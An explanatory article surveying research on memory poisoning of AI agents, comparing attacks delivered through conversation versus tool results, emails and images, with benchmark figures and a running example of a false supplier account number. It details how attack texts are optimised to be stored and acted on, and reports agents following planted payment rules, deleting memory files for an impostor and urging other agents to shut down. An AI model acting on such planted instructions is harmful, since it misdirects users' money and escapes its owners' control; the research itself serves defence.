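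The software has some evidence of what the user intended. It can detect that a prompt came from a link, and it could keep that information after the user presses Enter, along with whether the user edited the text. With the merchant's button, the assistant could then write the summary immediately but wait for the joiner's separate approval before saving anything about the merchant.

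## What a stored false entry does in later sessions

When an assistant saves an entry, its software may still have a record of whether the text came from a link, an email or the user. In a later session, the model usually receives only the entry, without its source.

Pulipaka and colleagues recreated how several assistants present stored memories to the model. Their Claude set-up places the memories inside the system prompt, their GPT set-up puts them in a numbered list in a second system message, and their Gemini set-up adds them at the end of the system prompt. A sentence saved to memory from a stranger's email can therefore appear alongside the developer's instructions in a later session.

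This may help explain why, in the same study, false memories that would send private data to an outsider were among the hardest to get models to store, yet the most likely to be acted on once stored. When the researchers inserted action memories directly, all six models acted on this kind more often than on any other, in 44% to 67% of tests. The researchers suggest that agents struggle to tell such actions from an ordinary workflow. For example, an order to copy invoices to an unknown address looks suspicious in an email, but looks like a bookkeeping rule when it appears in a list of the firm's preferences.

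Lin and colleagues describe an attack called MCFA, in which a stored entry, once retrieved, overrides the user's current explicit instruction and dictates which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.

When a model doesn't act on a false entry, its response rarely mentions the entry. GPT-5.4 did not use the false action memory in 103 of 200 tests, and it openly refused in only six of those 103. The entry then stays in the store, and the model can still act on it when a later request is closer to its subject.

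### One tool result, followed for up to 60 sessions

Most of the studies described so far test a single later session. *MemoryDojo* has 155 task sequences, most of which include several later sessions. In 93 of them, the agent works in one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack) for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

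The researchers add the attack text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and do nothing more. The text gives the agent a standing instruction, such as transferring $10 to a particular account. Before each session, the memory system retrieves entries and places them before the user's request. After the session, it receives a record of the request, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results and the final reply, and stores what it selects in its own format. These tests therefore cover only poisoning through content the agent reads, and they plant instructions rather than false facts.

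The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with five memory systems. The table gives results for the single-domain sequences, first with a plain attack text and then with one optimised for the memory system. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which at least one retrieved item contained all or part of the attack. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

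| Memory system | Write rate, plain | Write rate, optimised | Retrieval rate, plain | Retrieval rate, optimised | Later tasks affected, plain | Later tasks affected, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 97.85% | 89.84% | 93.37% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 100% | 33.43% | 30.61% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 95.70% | 64.88% | 72.21% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 77.42% | 56.70% | 71.65% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
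| Memora | 97.85% | 98.92% | 86.18% | 92.81% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

The share of tasks affected is this retrieval rate multiplied by the use rate. For A-MEM with the plain text, that is 89.84% × 23.39% ≈ 21.0%. Multiplying by the write rate as well would count failed writes twice, because the retrieval rate already covers every later session, including those in runs where nothing reached memory.

A-MEM and Graphiti both stored the attack almost every time, but A-MEM retrieved it far more often. A-MEM saves each session as a note and searches those notes, so it can return the original wording. Graphiti also keeps the session text, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the exact attack text, but the facts it returned did not include the attack. Mem0 saves only extracted facts, which is probably why it stored the attack less often.

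Graphiti would probably protect the joinery firm less than these figures suggest. "The timber supplier has this account number" is itself a short fact about how two things are related, so Graphiti could well extract and return it.

Memora can retrieve a false entry indirectly. It stores short facts linked to full records of the sessions they came from, and retrieving a fact can also retrieve the linked record. In one example, a harmless fact led to a record that contained the attack, which the search itself had not returned. At the firm, a true note about the supplier's delivery days could bring back the whole email, which also announced the "new" account.

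### What optimising the text changed

To optimise the text, the researchers gave a language model a description of the memory system and had it propose revisions. They tested these on made-up tasks and told the model whether each failed attempt had gone wrong when writing to memory, at retrieval or in the agent's behaviour. They then tested the best version on the real benchmark.

Most of the gain came from the last step. A-MEM stored and retrieved the optimised text about as often as the plain text, but its use rate rose from 23% to 47%. Letta's rose from 24% to 64%. Mem0's write, retrieval and use rates all rose. Graphiti's results barely changed because its retrieval rate stayed near 30%.

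The same optimised texts often had less effect with other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the attack in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 0.28% of tasks. The researchers had tuned the texts on GPT-5.6-Luna, so these figures may be low partly because the texts suited the other models poorly, not because those models were more resistant. Memora with GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, with 49% of later tasks affected.

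### Persistence and propagation

A false entry can reach a later session in two ways. In persistence, the memory system retrieves the entry it wrote when the attack arrived. In propagation, it retrieves another entry that contains the attack, either because a new session produced a copy or because the system rewrote an older, harmless entry to include it.

Suppose the assistant stores the fraudster's account number in March, drafts a payment to that account in April, and records that it did so. In May, it may retrieve the March entry, the April record or both. If the bookkeeper deletes only the March entry, the false number remains in the April record, which accurately describes the draft and so looks like a precedent for using the account again.

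With the plain attack text, the original entry alone accounted for 60% to 82% of the sessions in which the attack came back, depending on the memory system. Copies played some part in the rest. Optimising the text made copies more common:

| Memory system | Sessions with a copy, plain | Sessions with a copy, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% |

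(Shares of the later sessions in which the system retrieved the attack.)

The researchers suggest that several matching entries make the instruction look like an established requirement, so the agent follows it more readily. But the entries could also be a result of the obedience, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

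It probably also understates how easily copies form. The researchers left retrieved memories out of the record they sent for storage, so an entry could not be copied merely by appearing in the context. Software that summarises the whole context could copy it that way.

Lin and colleagues point out that one stored procedure shapes which procedures the agent develops later, so its influence can outlast the original wording. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack on agents that update their own memory, and found that routinely cutting old text, summarising it and ranking it for retrieval did not reliably remove the malicious instruction. The agents could still seem useful on normal tasks, which gives a user little reason to look for a problem.

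A few false entries can change an agent's behavior. In the tests for *MemoryGraft*, a small number of invented records of past successes accounted for a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for relevant requests. The agent then took shortcuts such as skipping validation or reusing out-of-date results.

### How time and other memories weaken the entry

In the mixed sequences of *MemoryDojo*, the share of tasks affected fell over time on four of the five systems. On the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. Letta shows the model a small "core" memory in every session, in addition to the parts it searches, so the model sees an entry in the core whether or not a search would retrieve it.

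Whether the agent carried out the attack depended more on the subject of the later task than on how far the task came after the attack. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 22.3% of later tasks in the attack's own domain and in 3.5% of tasks in other domains. A-MEM retrieved the attack in 66% of sessions in those other domains, so the model usually didn't act on the attack even when it was retrieved.

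The researchers then gave each memory system a history of about 50 harmless sessions, averaging roughly 500 messages, before running the same mixed sequences. This weakened the attack on every system, though by different amounts.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate, no history | Retrieval rate, with history | Later tasks affected, no history | Later tasks affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
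| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no affected tasks, although it still stored the attack in 96% of runs. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material. If so, the attack was still stored but was no longer guaranteed to be in the model's context.

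A related test supports this. Moving the attack from the first session to the middle of a single-domain sequence reduced the share of later tasks affected on Letta from 46.3% to 6.7%. On Mem0, the share rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. An assistant built like Letta would therefore be most at risk when it is new and has little else in memory.

An attack that succeeds in few tasks can still reach many users. On Memora, with the long history, the agent carried out the attack in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the runs. One misdirected payment is enough to hurt the joinery firm, so the share of runs may be the more relevant figure.

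### Working out an end-to-end rate

The step-by-step rates from Xie and colleagues come from XSPI-Bench, which has 486 cases in e-commerce, travel and finance, run on an agent similar to OpenClaw. In each case, the agent receives the attack and may save something to memory. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation and make an ordinary request in a new session. The end-to-end attack success rate averaged 41.9% across five models.

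That average can't clearly be assigned to either route. The study's classification of attacks includes user messages, outside content and tool results as sources, but the main results don't separate them. In the tests as described, the agent first receives an "adversarial request", which sounds closer to the conversation route. The cases also use several kinds of stored state, such as work files, not just memory.

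The e-commerce results mentioned earlier for two of the models work out as follows:

GLM-5.1: 37.0% × 93.3% × 100% ≈ 34.5%

Llama-3.1-8B: 96.3% × 74.4% × 39.6% ≈ 28.4%

Out of 1,000 attempts, the numbers left after each step would be:

| | GLM-5.1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 370 | 963 |
| Put in front of the model later | 345 | 716 |
| Acted on | 345 | 284 |

The totals are similar, but the two models are weak at different stages. Better protection when an entry is written would help Llama's users most, while GLM's users have almost no protection once an entry is stored.

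An attacker who raised GLM's write rate to Llama's would probably succeed less often than the roughly 90% obtained by multiplying the rates (96.3% × 93.3% × 100%), because that calculation assumes the extra entries would work as well as the ones GLM already stores. Judging from the figures by aim, GLM stored at most about 7 in every 100 false preferences in e-commerce, so its 100% use rate comes almost entirely from facts and actions. Llama stored at least 89 in every 100 false preferences, and none of them changed its choice.

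Other runs in the study support this. When the researchers disguised the request to store a false preference, GLM's write rate rose from 18.5% to 81.5%, but its end-to-end rate rose only from 3.7% to 18.5%.

The multiplication also works only within one set of results. Multiplying the study's average rates for the three steps gives about 43%, while Xie and colleagues report 41.9%, because multiplying averages generally gives a different result from multiplying the rates within each set and then averaging.

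### Memory that loads every time

Whether the model saw the false information again depended heavily on where the agent had stored it. The information reached the model every time if it was somewhere the software loads into every session, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. In 79.4% of the failures at this step, the agent hadn't searched.

Always loading memory may be only slightly more dangerous than searching it. In the sleeper tests, the model that selected memories picked out the false entry for at least 90% of related requests. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that loading everything would have raised the highest end-to-end rate from 73.9% to 80.0% for false memories about behaviour, and from 66.0% to 68.0% for those about actions. A memory that has to be searched protects the user when the agent fails to search or searches badly, but the same failures would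 also lose memories the user wants.

If the joinery firm's assistant drafted the timber payment without searching its memory, it would retrieve neither the false account number nor the true one, and would have to ask the bookkeeper or check an old invoice.

### Facts, actions and preferences

Success depended even more on what the false entry was meant to change. In XSPI-Bench, attempts to change a fact succeeded end to end in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for actions and 6.8% for preferences.

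Xie and colleagues explain this by how much each aim requires the model to change what it does. A false fact requires the least change, because the model can accept it as background and keep making decisions as before. A false account number fits this description, since the assistant still does what the bookkeeper asked, but with the wrong number. An entry meant to change an action has to alter how the agent uses its tools, and one meant to change a preference has to replace the criteria the agent was already using to choose. When an entry reached the model and had no effect, the most common reason was that the agent had kept its existing criteria (52.7% of such failures).

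Pulipaka and colleagues found almost the opposite for preferences. Memories promoting a product or brand influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, more than any other type of behaviour memory they tested. Half of the later conversations were on unrelated subjects, where false memories rarely had any effect, so the rate for related subjects alone must have been much higher.

Part of the gap comes from what each figure measures. The 41.5% is a use rate, since the researchers had placed the memories in the store, while the 6.8% also counts preferences that the agent never stored or retrieved. The scoring also differs. In the sleeper tests, a judge model rated each conversation from 1 (no influence) to 4, and anything above 1 counted, including a brief, unrequested mention of the brand. But a stricter count doesn't close the gap, since ratings of 3 or 4 still made up 16% to 38% of conversations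 across all types of behaviour memory, depending on the model.

The later task probably matters more. In XSPI-Bench, a false preference has to sway a choice for which the agent already has criteria. In the sleeper tests, the later session is an open conversation of three to six turns, often with no single right answer, so a stored preference can shape the reply without contradicting anything the user asked for.

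Suppose the timber merchant's button has stored a false preference for that merchant in the memory of the joinery firm's assistant. If the joiner asks for the cheapest oak that can arrive by Friday, the assistant will probably choose by price and delivery date instead of the stored preference. If the joiner asks where to buy good oak, nothing in the request would override the preference. The 6.8% is therefore weak evidence of what happens with the second kind of question, which is the kind a company planting recommendations would want to influence.

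## Which route succeeds more often

For both routes, some of the tests described so far found write rates near 100% and others found very low rates. Almost every test used its own agent, false entries and definition of success, so any gap between MINJA's figures and the sleeper study's would mostly reflect differences between the tests. *MemHarmBench* allows a closer comparison because it runs both routes on the same agents and scores them the same way.

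### Both routes in one benchmark

The benchmark has 288 cases. In 96, a false rule arrives directly, in the task instruction, and in the other 192 it arrives indirectly, in outside content such as an imported spreadsheet. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running every case three times on each of the four combinations, for 3,456 episodes. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

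Each episode has up to four steps:

1. *Exposure.* The agent gets a business task and, with it, the false rule. One such rule changes the account to which an expense payment should go.
2. *Memory check.* A judge model looks for the complete rule in the agent's saved memory. If the rule isn't there, the agent gets one follow-up message in the same session, and the judge looks again.
3. *Removal.* The researchers take away the source of the rule but keep the memory. On Claude Code they keep the product's saved state, which may include material other than memory.
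4. *Fresh session.* The agent gets an ordinary task that neither mentions the attacker's choice nor asks the agent to look up the rule. The judge checks whether the finished work uses that choice.

Only episodes that pass the memory check reach the fresh session. Among those, OpenClaw adopted the attacker's choice in 89.05% of direct cases and 75.69% of indirect ones. Claude Code did so in 78.41% of direct cases and 60.94% of indirect ones.

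The paper's appendix also gives the number of attempts, so end-to-end rates can be calculated. On OpenClaw with GPT-5, for example, 576 indirect attempts put the rule into memory 480 times, and the agent later adopted the attacker's choice 360 times, an end-to-end rate of 62.5% (360 ÷ 576).

| Agent and model | Write rate, direct | Write rate, indirect | Adopted once stored, direct | Adopted once stored, indirect | End-to-end, direct | End-to-end, indirect |
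|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 87.5% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 59.4% | 65.6% | 49.5% |

Across all four combinations, direct attempts succeeded 73.2% of the time and indirect ones 56.6%. Most of that gap arose after the agents had stored the rule. They stored it in 87.5% of direct attempts and 83.3% of indirect ones, but then acted on 83.6% of the stored rules delivered directly and only 68.0% of those delivered indirectly.

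This is surprising because the source is no longer present in the fresh session, but the stored text may differ between the routes. An entry might record that the rule came from an imported file, which could make the model more cautious. The direct cases might also word their rules more forcefully. On Claude Code, other material saved from the first session could also have influenced the model. The published results don't show which of these explanations apply.

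### What else could explain the gap

The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of cases directly, partly because the adoption rates cover only rules that reached memory. The end-to-end rates largely avoid this problem, but they omit cases in which a rule influenced the agent without passing the memory check.

Their other reason is that the two sets contain different cases. Half of the indirect cases target outsiders, for example by changing a review score or adding a recipient to a message, but none of the direct cases do. Leaving out the cases that target outsiders widens the gap, because the indirect adoption rate falls to 71.8% on OpenClaw and 57.7% on Claude Code. The attackers' aims therefore don't explain why direct cases did better.

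Details of the text could still affect how often an attack succeeded. In a separate test with GPT-5, the researchers varied only how relevant the description of the attacker's promoted option was to the task. With the more relevant description, adoption across all attempts rose from 20% to 45% on OpenClaw and from 15% to 35% on Claude Code. Both increases are larger than the gap between the routes, and every case in this test used the indirect route.

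The exposure task also helps the indirect attack more than a typical request would. In the expense example, the user asks the agent to adopt the workflow rules in the imported file and confirm that it has done so. A bookkeeper who asks only for a summary of the morning's emails gives no such permission, so the agent would probably save a rule planted in one of them less often.

In the direct attacks, the speaker is a collaborator with few privileges, like the temporary contractor at the joinery firm. The results therefore don't show how readily an assistant would store the same rule if the bookkeeper stated it.

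The 3,456 episodes also provide less independent evidence than they might seem to. The cases come from only 24 templates, 8 direct and 16 indirect. For each agent and model, the number of rules stored was the same in all three repetitions, and the indirect write rate was the same for all twelve of the attackers' aims. Separate runs of a language model would normally vary more, and the paper doesn't explain why these didn't.

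### A benchmark with the opposite result

Gao, Xia and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. Their benchmark, *MemPoison*, is separate from the trigger attack of the same name and has 1,227 cases. Without a defence, the share of later answers that matched the attacker's aim averaged 60.56% when the attack came through the user's messages, 63.82% through tool results and 63.85% through messages from other agents.

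The test provides little evidence about which route succeeds more often, although the researchers conclude that outside content is the more critical channel. In the undefended runs, the software stores every false entry automatically, so the model never has to decide whether to believe the bookkeeper or an email. The results reflect only what happens after the entry is stored.

Poisoning succeeded more often through tool results than through user messages on nine of the ten models, with GLM-4-32B as the exception. This agreement doesn't rule out an imbalance in the cases, because all ten models faced the same ones and an imbalance would affect them all. The researchers began with equal numbers of scenarios for each channel but discarded many during review, leaving 481 cases for user messages and 513 for tool results.

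A modest imbalance in the kinds of false entries each channel received would be enough to explain the difference between their success rates. Entries that stay dormant until a particular situation arises succeeded 76.72% of the time, compared with 45.37% for a single, openly harmful entry. If one channel had ten percentage points more of the dormant kind and ten fewer of the open kind, its average would rise by 0.10 × (76.72 − 45.37) ≈ 3.1 points, which is about the whole difference between the channels.

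*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that draft compliance documents, found the same pattern as *MemHarmBench* in a test without memory. Attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time when the researchers added them to the prompt and 57.0% when they embedded them in a source document. Every type of attack succeeded more often through the prompt. The two percentages are almost identical to the end-to-end rates from *MemHarmBench*, which must be a coincidence because the tasks are so different.

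The same text is probably somewhat more likely to succeed when it arrives with the user's instructions, but how much more likely is uncertain.

### The same route with different software

Two other studies do not compare the routes, because neither tests both. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory systems through emails and calendar invitations. The false content reached memory in about 98% of attempts and changed the agent's later behaviour in about 60%. It reached memory so often because most of these systems store something from every message without checking whether it is safe.

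Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, had the opposite experience with Claude Code and Codex. They tried to use outside content to change the files that hold a user's standing instructions, but their early attempts didn't easily succeed. They then put the hostile text in those files directly to study its later effects.

*MemHarmBench* got Claude Code to store most of its indirect rules. The request to adopt the file's rules may explain much of the difference. But the two studies also used different models, and a user's instruction file may be better protected than the agent's own notes.

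Write rates on the content route therefore range from very low to almost 100%, depending on the software and the user's request. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), just moving the hostile text from the bottom of a source to the top raised the write rate from 59.6% to 73.3%. For the joinery firm, the choice of assistant could easily matter more than whether a false account number arrives by email or in conversation.

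### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would change only the route. The researchers would write one sentence giving a false account number for the timber supplier and use one agent whose memory already holds the firm's real records. The sentence would be in the bookkeeper's message in half of the runs and in an email in the other half. In every run, the bookkeeper would ask for a summary of the morning's post, and for the month's payments in a later session. Every attempt would count, including those that stored nothing.

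If the routes differed only after the entries were saved, the researchers could copy each route's entries into fresh memory stores and rewrite them in identical words. If that removed the difference, the wording had caused it. Otherwise, the cause would probably be something else the software keeps, such as a label for the source.

Testing identical sentences on both routes would isolate the effect of the route, but it wouldn't show which route gives a determined attacker the better chance. People announce new bank details differently in a chat than in an email, and attackers can tailor their text to the route. A second version of the experiment would therefore give an attack program the same number of practice attempts on each route and compare its best results.

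### Tasks that look normal

An attack that changes the assistant's work may still fail if the user notices. In *MemHarmBench*, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task, and showed no anomaly such as looping or contradicting itself in 55.71% of the indirect episodes that reached the fresh session. Those episodes make up roughly 46% of all indirect attempts. The paper gives no matching figure for direct attempts.

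The rule that changes where a payment goes most closely matches the supplier's false account number. The combined figure for that rule was 72.8%. The bookkeeper could find the problem only by checking the account number.

Images can also contain hostile instructions. The researchers showed Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, a webpage on which one seller's picture contained an instruction to remember to rank that seller first. Each version had 240 runs.

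| Version of the page | Write rate | Seller ranked first later, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Image with the instruction | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Same words as ordinary text | 60.0% | 42.5% |

Instructions placed in an image succeeded nearly as often as instructions written as text, and a filter that reads only a page's text would miss the image version. This comparison is better controlled than the one between direct and indirect cases, because the researchers matched the pages and changed only the form of the instruction.

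They also tested on Claude Code how quickly a false preference fades. After the attack, the agent worked through up to four unrelated business sessions, none of which asked it to correct or delete anything. By the fourth, the share of all runs in which the agent adopted the attacker's choice had fallen from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports high attack success in several settings after five harmless interactions. Both tests used outside content, so they don't show whether memory entries planted through conversation fade at the same speed.

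### Success per attempt and reach

All these rates describe one attempt on one assistant. An attacker may care more about how many assistants end up with the false entry, which also depends on how many are exposed to the attack. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that in indirect attacks in general, a single poisoned webpage or document can affect every system that reads it, with no extra work for the attacker.

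If *n* assistants read the same page and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is *n* × *p*. For a conversation with one assistant, the direct rate from *MemHarmBench* gives 0.73 expected successes. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, a plain false fact in outside content had an end-to-end success rate of only about 0.5% on OpenClaw. At that rate, a page would match the conversation's expected successes once about 150 assistants had read it, and would be expected to succeed five times if 1,000 read it.

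The successes may be spread unevenly across pages. Assistants with the same model and software often react to a page in the same way, so a page might fail on all of them or succeed on almost all.

The attacker can also make several attempts on one assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues account for this with a second measure, which counts a case as a successful write if at least one of several versions of the attack gets into memory. A fraudster who can keep sending emails has more chances to succeed than a visitor who has one minute at the bookkeeper's laptop.

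Researchers rarely measure both how many agents an attack reaches and what an agent remembers of it. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks through social media, reports that research on hostile ideas spreading between agents has counted how many agents carry the idea but has not measured what one ordinary agent retains. Most of the memory tests described here measure what an agent retains but not how many agents the idea reaches.

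Reaching many users helps an attacker less when the false entry is specific. The false account number for the timber supplier can only misdirect payments from firms that buy from that supplier, although the fraudster could email all of them. By contrast, a false preference for a timber merchant could influence anyone who buys wood.

Conversation can also reach many people, through a group channel or a shared memory. The "Summarize with AI" button can reach even more, because any number of readers can click it and send the merchant's prompt to their own assistants. If text in the user's message does succeed more often per attempt, the button combines that advantage with the reach of a webpage.

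## How far the comparisons with stored injection and social engineering hold

Researchers often compare memory poisoning to one of two older kinds of attack. In stored injection, an attacker gets a program to save some text, and software later runs that text as code. In social engineering, an attacker deceives a person into doing something harmful. Stored injection seems to match the content route, where the assistant reads hostile text in a file, and social engineering seems to match the conversation route, where someone talks the assistant into believing something. The choice matters because each comparison suggests different defences.

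### Stored injection

Suppose the joinery firm's website has a page for customer comments. A visitor posts a comment containing a line of code that turns the page's heading green, and the site saves it. When another customer opens the page, even weeks later, the site includes the comment, and the customer's browser runs the code because it came from the firm's own site. This is called stored cross-site scripting. A real attacker would use it for something worse, such as taking over the customer's login.

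Xie and colleagues modelled their account of lasting prompt injection on this attack and divide it into four stages:

| Stage | On the website | In the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | A visitor posts a comment containing code | An email gives a false account number |
| Persistence | The site saves the comment | The assistant stores the number |
| Incorporation | The site puts the comment into another customer's page | The software puts the entry into the model's context |
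| Activation | The browser runs the code | The model drafts a payment to the fraudster |

Second-order SQL injection closely resembles memory poisoning. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases, and it uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text. A customer named O'Brien registers on the firm's site, and the registration program stores the name correctly. Months later, an invoicing program copies the name straight into a query. The database treats everything after the apostrophe as part of the command, and the query fails. An attacker could register a name that ends in a working command. The invoicing program's developer trusted the name because it came from the firm's own database. Similarly, an assistant's software may place a stranger's sentence among its developer's instructions because the sentence came from memory.

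Taint tracking can catch such attacks. The program labels data from an untrusted source as tainted and passes the label on to anything it computes from that data. It raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sink, an operation that could do harm. At the joinery firm, the email would be the source and the payment tool would be the sink.

### Text that software can't make harmless

Web developers prevent stored cross-site scripting by escaping the comment, which means replacing the characters that mark code with harmless equivalents. The next customer's browser then displays the code as text instead of running it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's name, so the database can't run the name, whatever it contains.

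David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because developers who know SQL injection may expect a similar cure. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model reads both as tokens. Marking outside text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, therefore makes attacks harder without ruling them out. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, but David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that no fix can cure, and limiting the harm it can do.

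One rule the post recommends is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This would stop the assistant from using the payment tool while it reads a stranger's email. But three weeks later, the model is reading only the memory entry and the bookkeeper's request. At that point, the rule helps only if the software has kept a record that the entry came from a stranger.

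Code is also more fragile than a false memory. One altered bracket can stop a script from running, but a false claim can still mislead the assistant after the assistant has reworded it.

Web developers rewrite text to make it harmless, but an assistant's rewording can make a claim more dangerous. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a webpage that says to resume a certain workflow for future monitor set-ups. The assistant stores this as one of the user's own workflows, and the entry no longer shows that a stranger wrote it. When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, wrote the memories, agents without a defence took the unauthorised action in 93.3% of later tasks in two sets of invented cases. A prompt-injection filter made no difference. A content filter cut the rate to 20% on one set but blocked half of the legitimate actions, and it stopped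 nothing on the other set, which used more indirect wording. The researchers had told the model to write helpful memories without tracking sources, so more careful software should do better.

Rewording also defeats simple taint tracking, as *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains. Text can also influence an action without leaving any trace in it. Suppose an email says that the timber supplier no longer takes confirmation calls. The assistant then drafts a payment without suggesting a call, and no word of the email appears in the draft. A tracker that flagged every payment following an email would flag the legitimate ones too. Labels may also disappear between sessions. According to *MemLineage* (2026), Fides, a tracking system for agents, erases its labels when a run ends, so they would have to be stored in the memory entry itself to last.

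The comparison with stored injection fails completely for a plain false fact. A sentence giving the supplier's "new" account number contains no code, so there is nothing to escape. If a fraudster posted it as a comment, a website could display it safely, but a reader who believed it would still pay the wrong account.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that separating instructions from data would be enough even if it were possible, though they don't respond to David C directly. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and a defence that ignores every claim in an email would also ignore genuine approvals.

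One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed authority for the assistant to act or made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors told the versions apart about as well as guessing, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard partly because some of the neutral emails also invited the assistant to reply. But a forged bank notice may be even harder to detect, since it can be identical to a genuine one except for the number.

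### Social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email that mentions a meeting last Thursday, lists routine tasks, and says the assistant has full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request.

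That email uses pretexting, inventing a situation in which the request makes sense, and it also appeals to authority. Other common techniques are starting with a small request and working up to a larger one, and repeating a claim. The Discord experiments by Shapira and colleagues include memory attacks that resemble pretexting, appeals to authority and escalating requests.

In one case, the non-owner's pretext was a proposal to write a constitution for the Discord server with the agent. The agent kept a link to this editable document in its memory. The non-owner later added invented holidays to the document, each with its own rules of behaviour. On one of these holidays, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

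Another non-owner impersonated the owner by changing their display name to the owner's. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory, and let the impostor change its instructions.

The closest case to a series of growing requests began with a real mistake by an agent, which had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them rejected each apology as inadequate and asked for more. The agent removed the researchers' names from its memory, showed what it had deleted, and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. This only partly matches memory poisoning, because the agent deleted true entries and didn't add false ones.

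Tests by Dash and colleagues showed that repetition works on the model that writes summaries. People may come to believe a claim they hear often, but a claim only has to seem worth keeping for the model to include it in a summary.

| Technique | Attack on memory | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexting | A proposal to write a constitution together | Assistant |
| Borrowed authority | A display name copied from the owner | Assistant |
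| Growing requests | Demands for ever larger amends | Assistant |
| Repetition | A claim restated throughout a document | Assistant |
| Pretexting by phone | A fraudster tells the joiner about a "new" account | User |
| Misleading label | A "Summarize with AI" button that also asks for a memory | User, and perhaps the assistant |

These cases don't show how much the social technique itself contributed. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 126,000 conversations that asked three reasoning models for help making controlled substances. Each persuasive prompt was compared with a similar control prompt that lacked the technique. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. An appeal to authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and starting with an easier request raised it from 47% to 83%. The researchers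 chose substances for which the models sometimes agreed and sometimes refused, which left room for persuasion to work. None of the conversations involved persistent memory.

False claims of authority made less difference in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it, so the model's readiness to act was a bigger problem than the false claim.

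### How an assistant differs from a deceived person

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to social engineering is misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and training can help people resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in how language models work, which the developer has to fix. The article adds that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. That is a fair warning, since training the bookkeeper won't change what the assistant stores from an email. But the comparison can also treat the assistant as the deceived employee. OpenAI later did this when it compared the assistant to a customer-service worker who will sometimes believe a false story and whose software therefore limits refunds.

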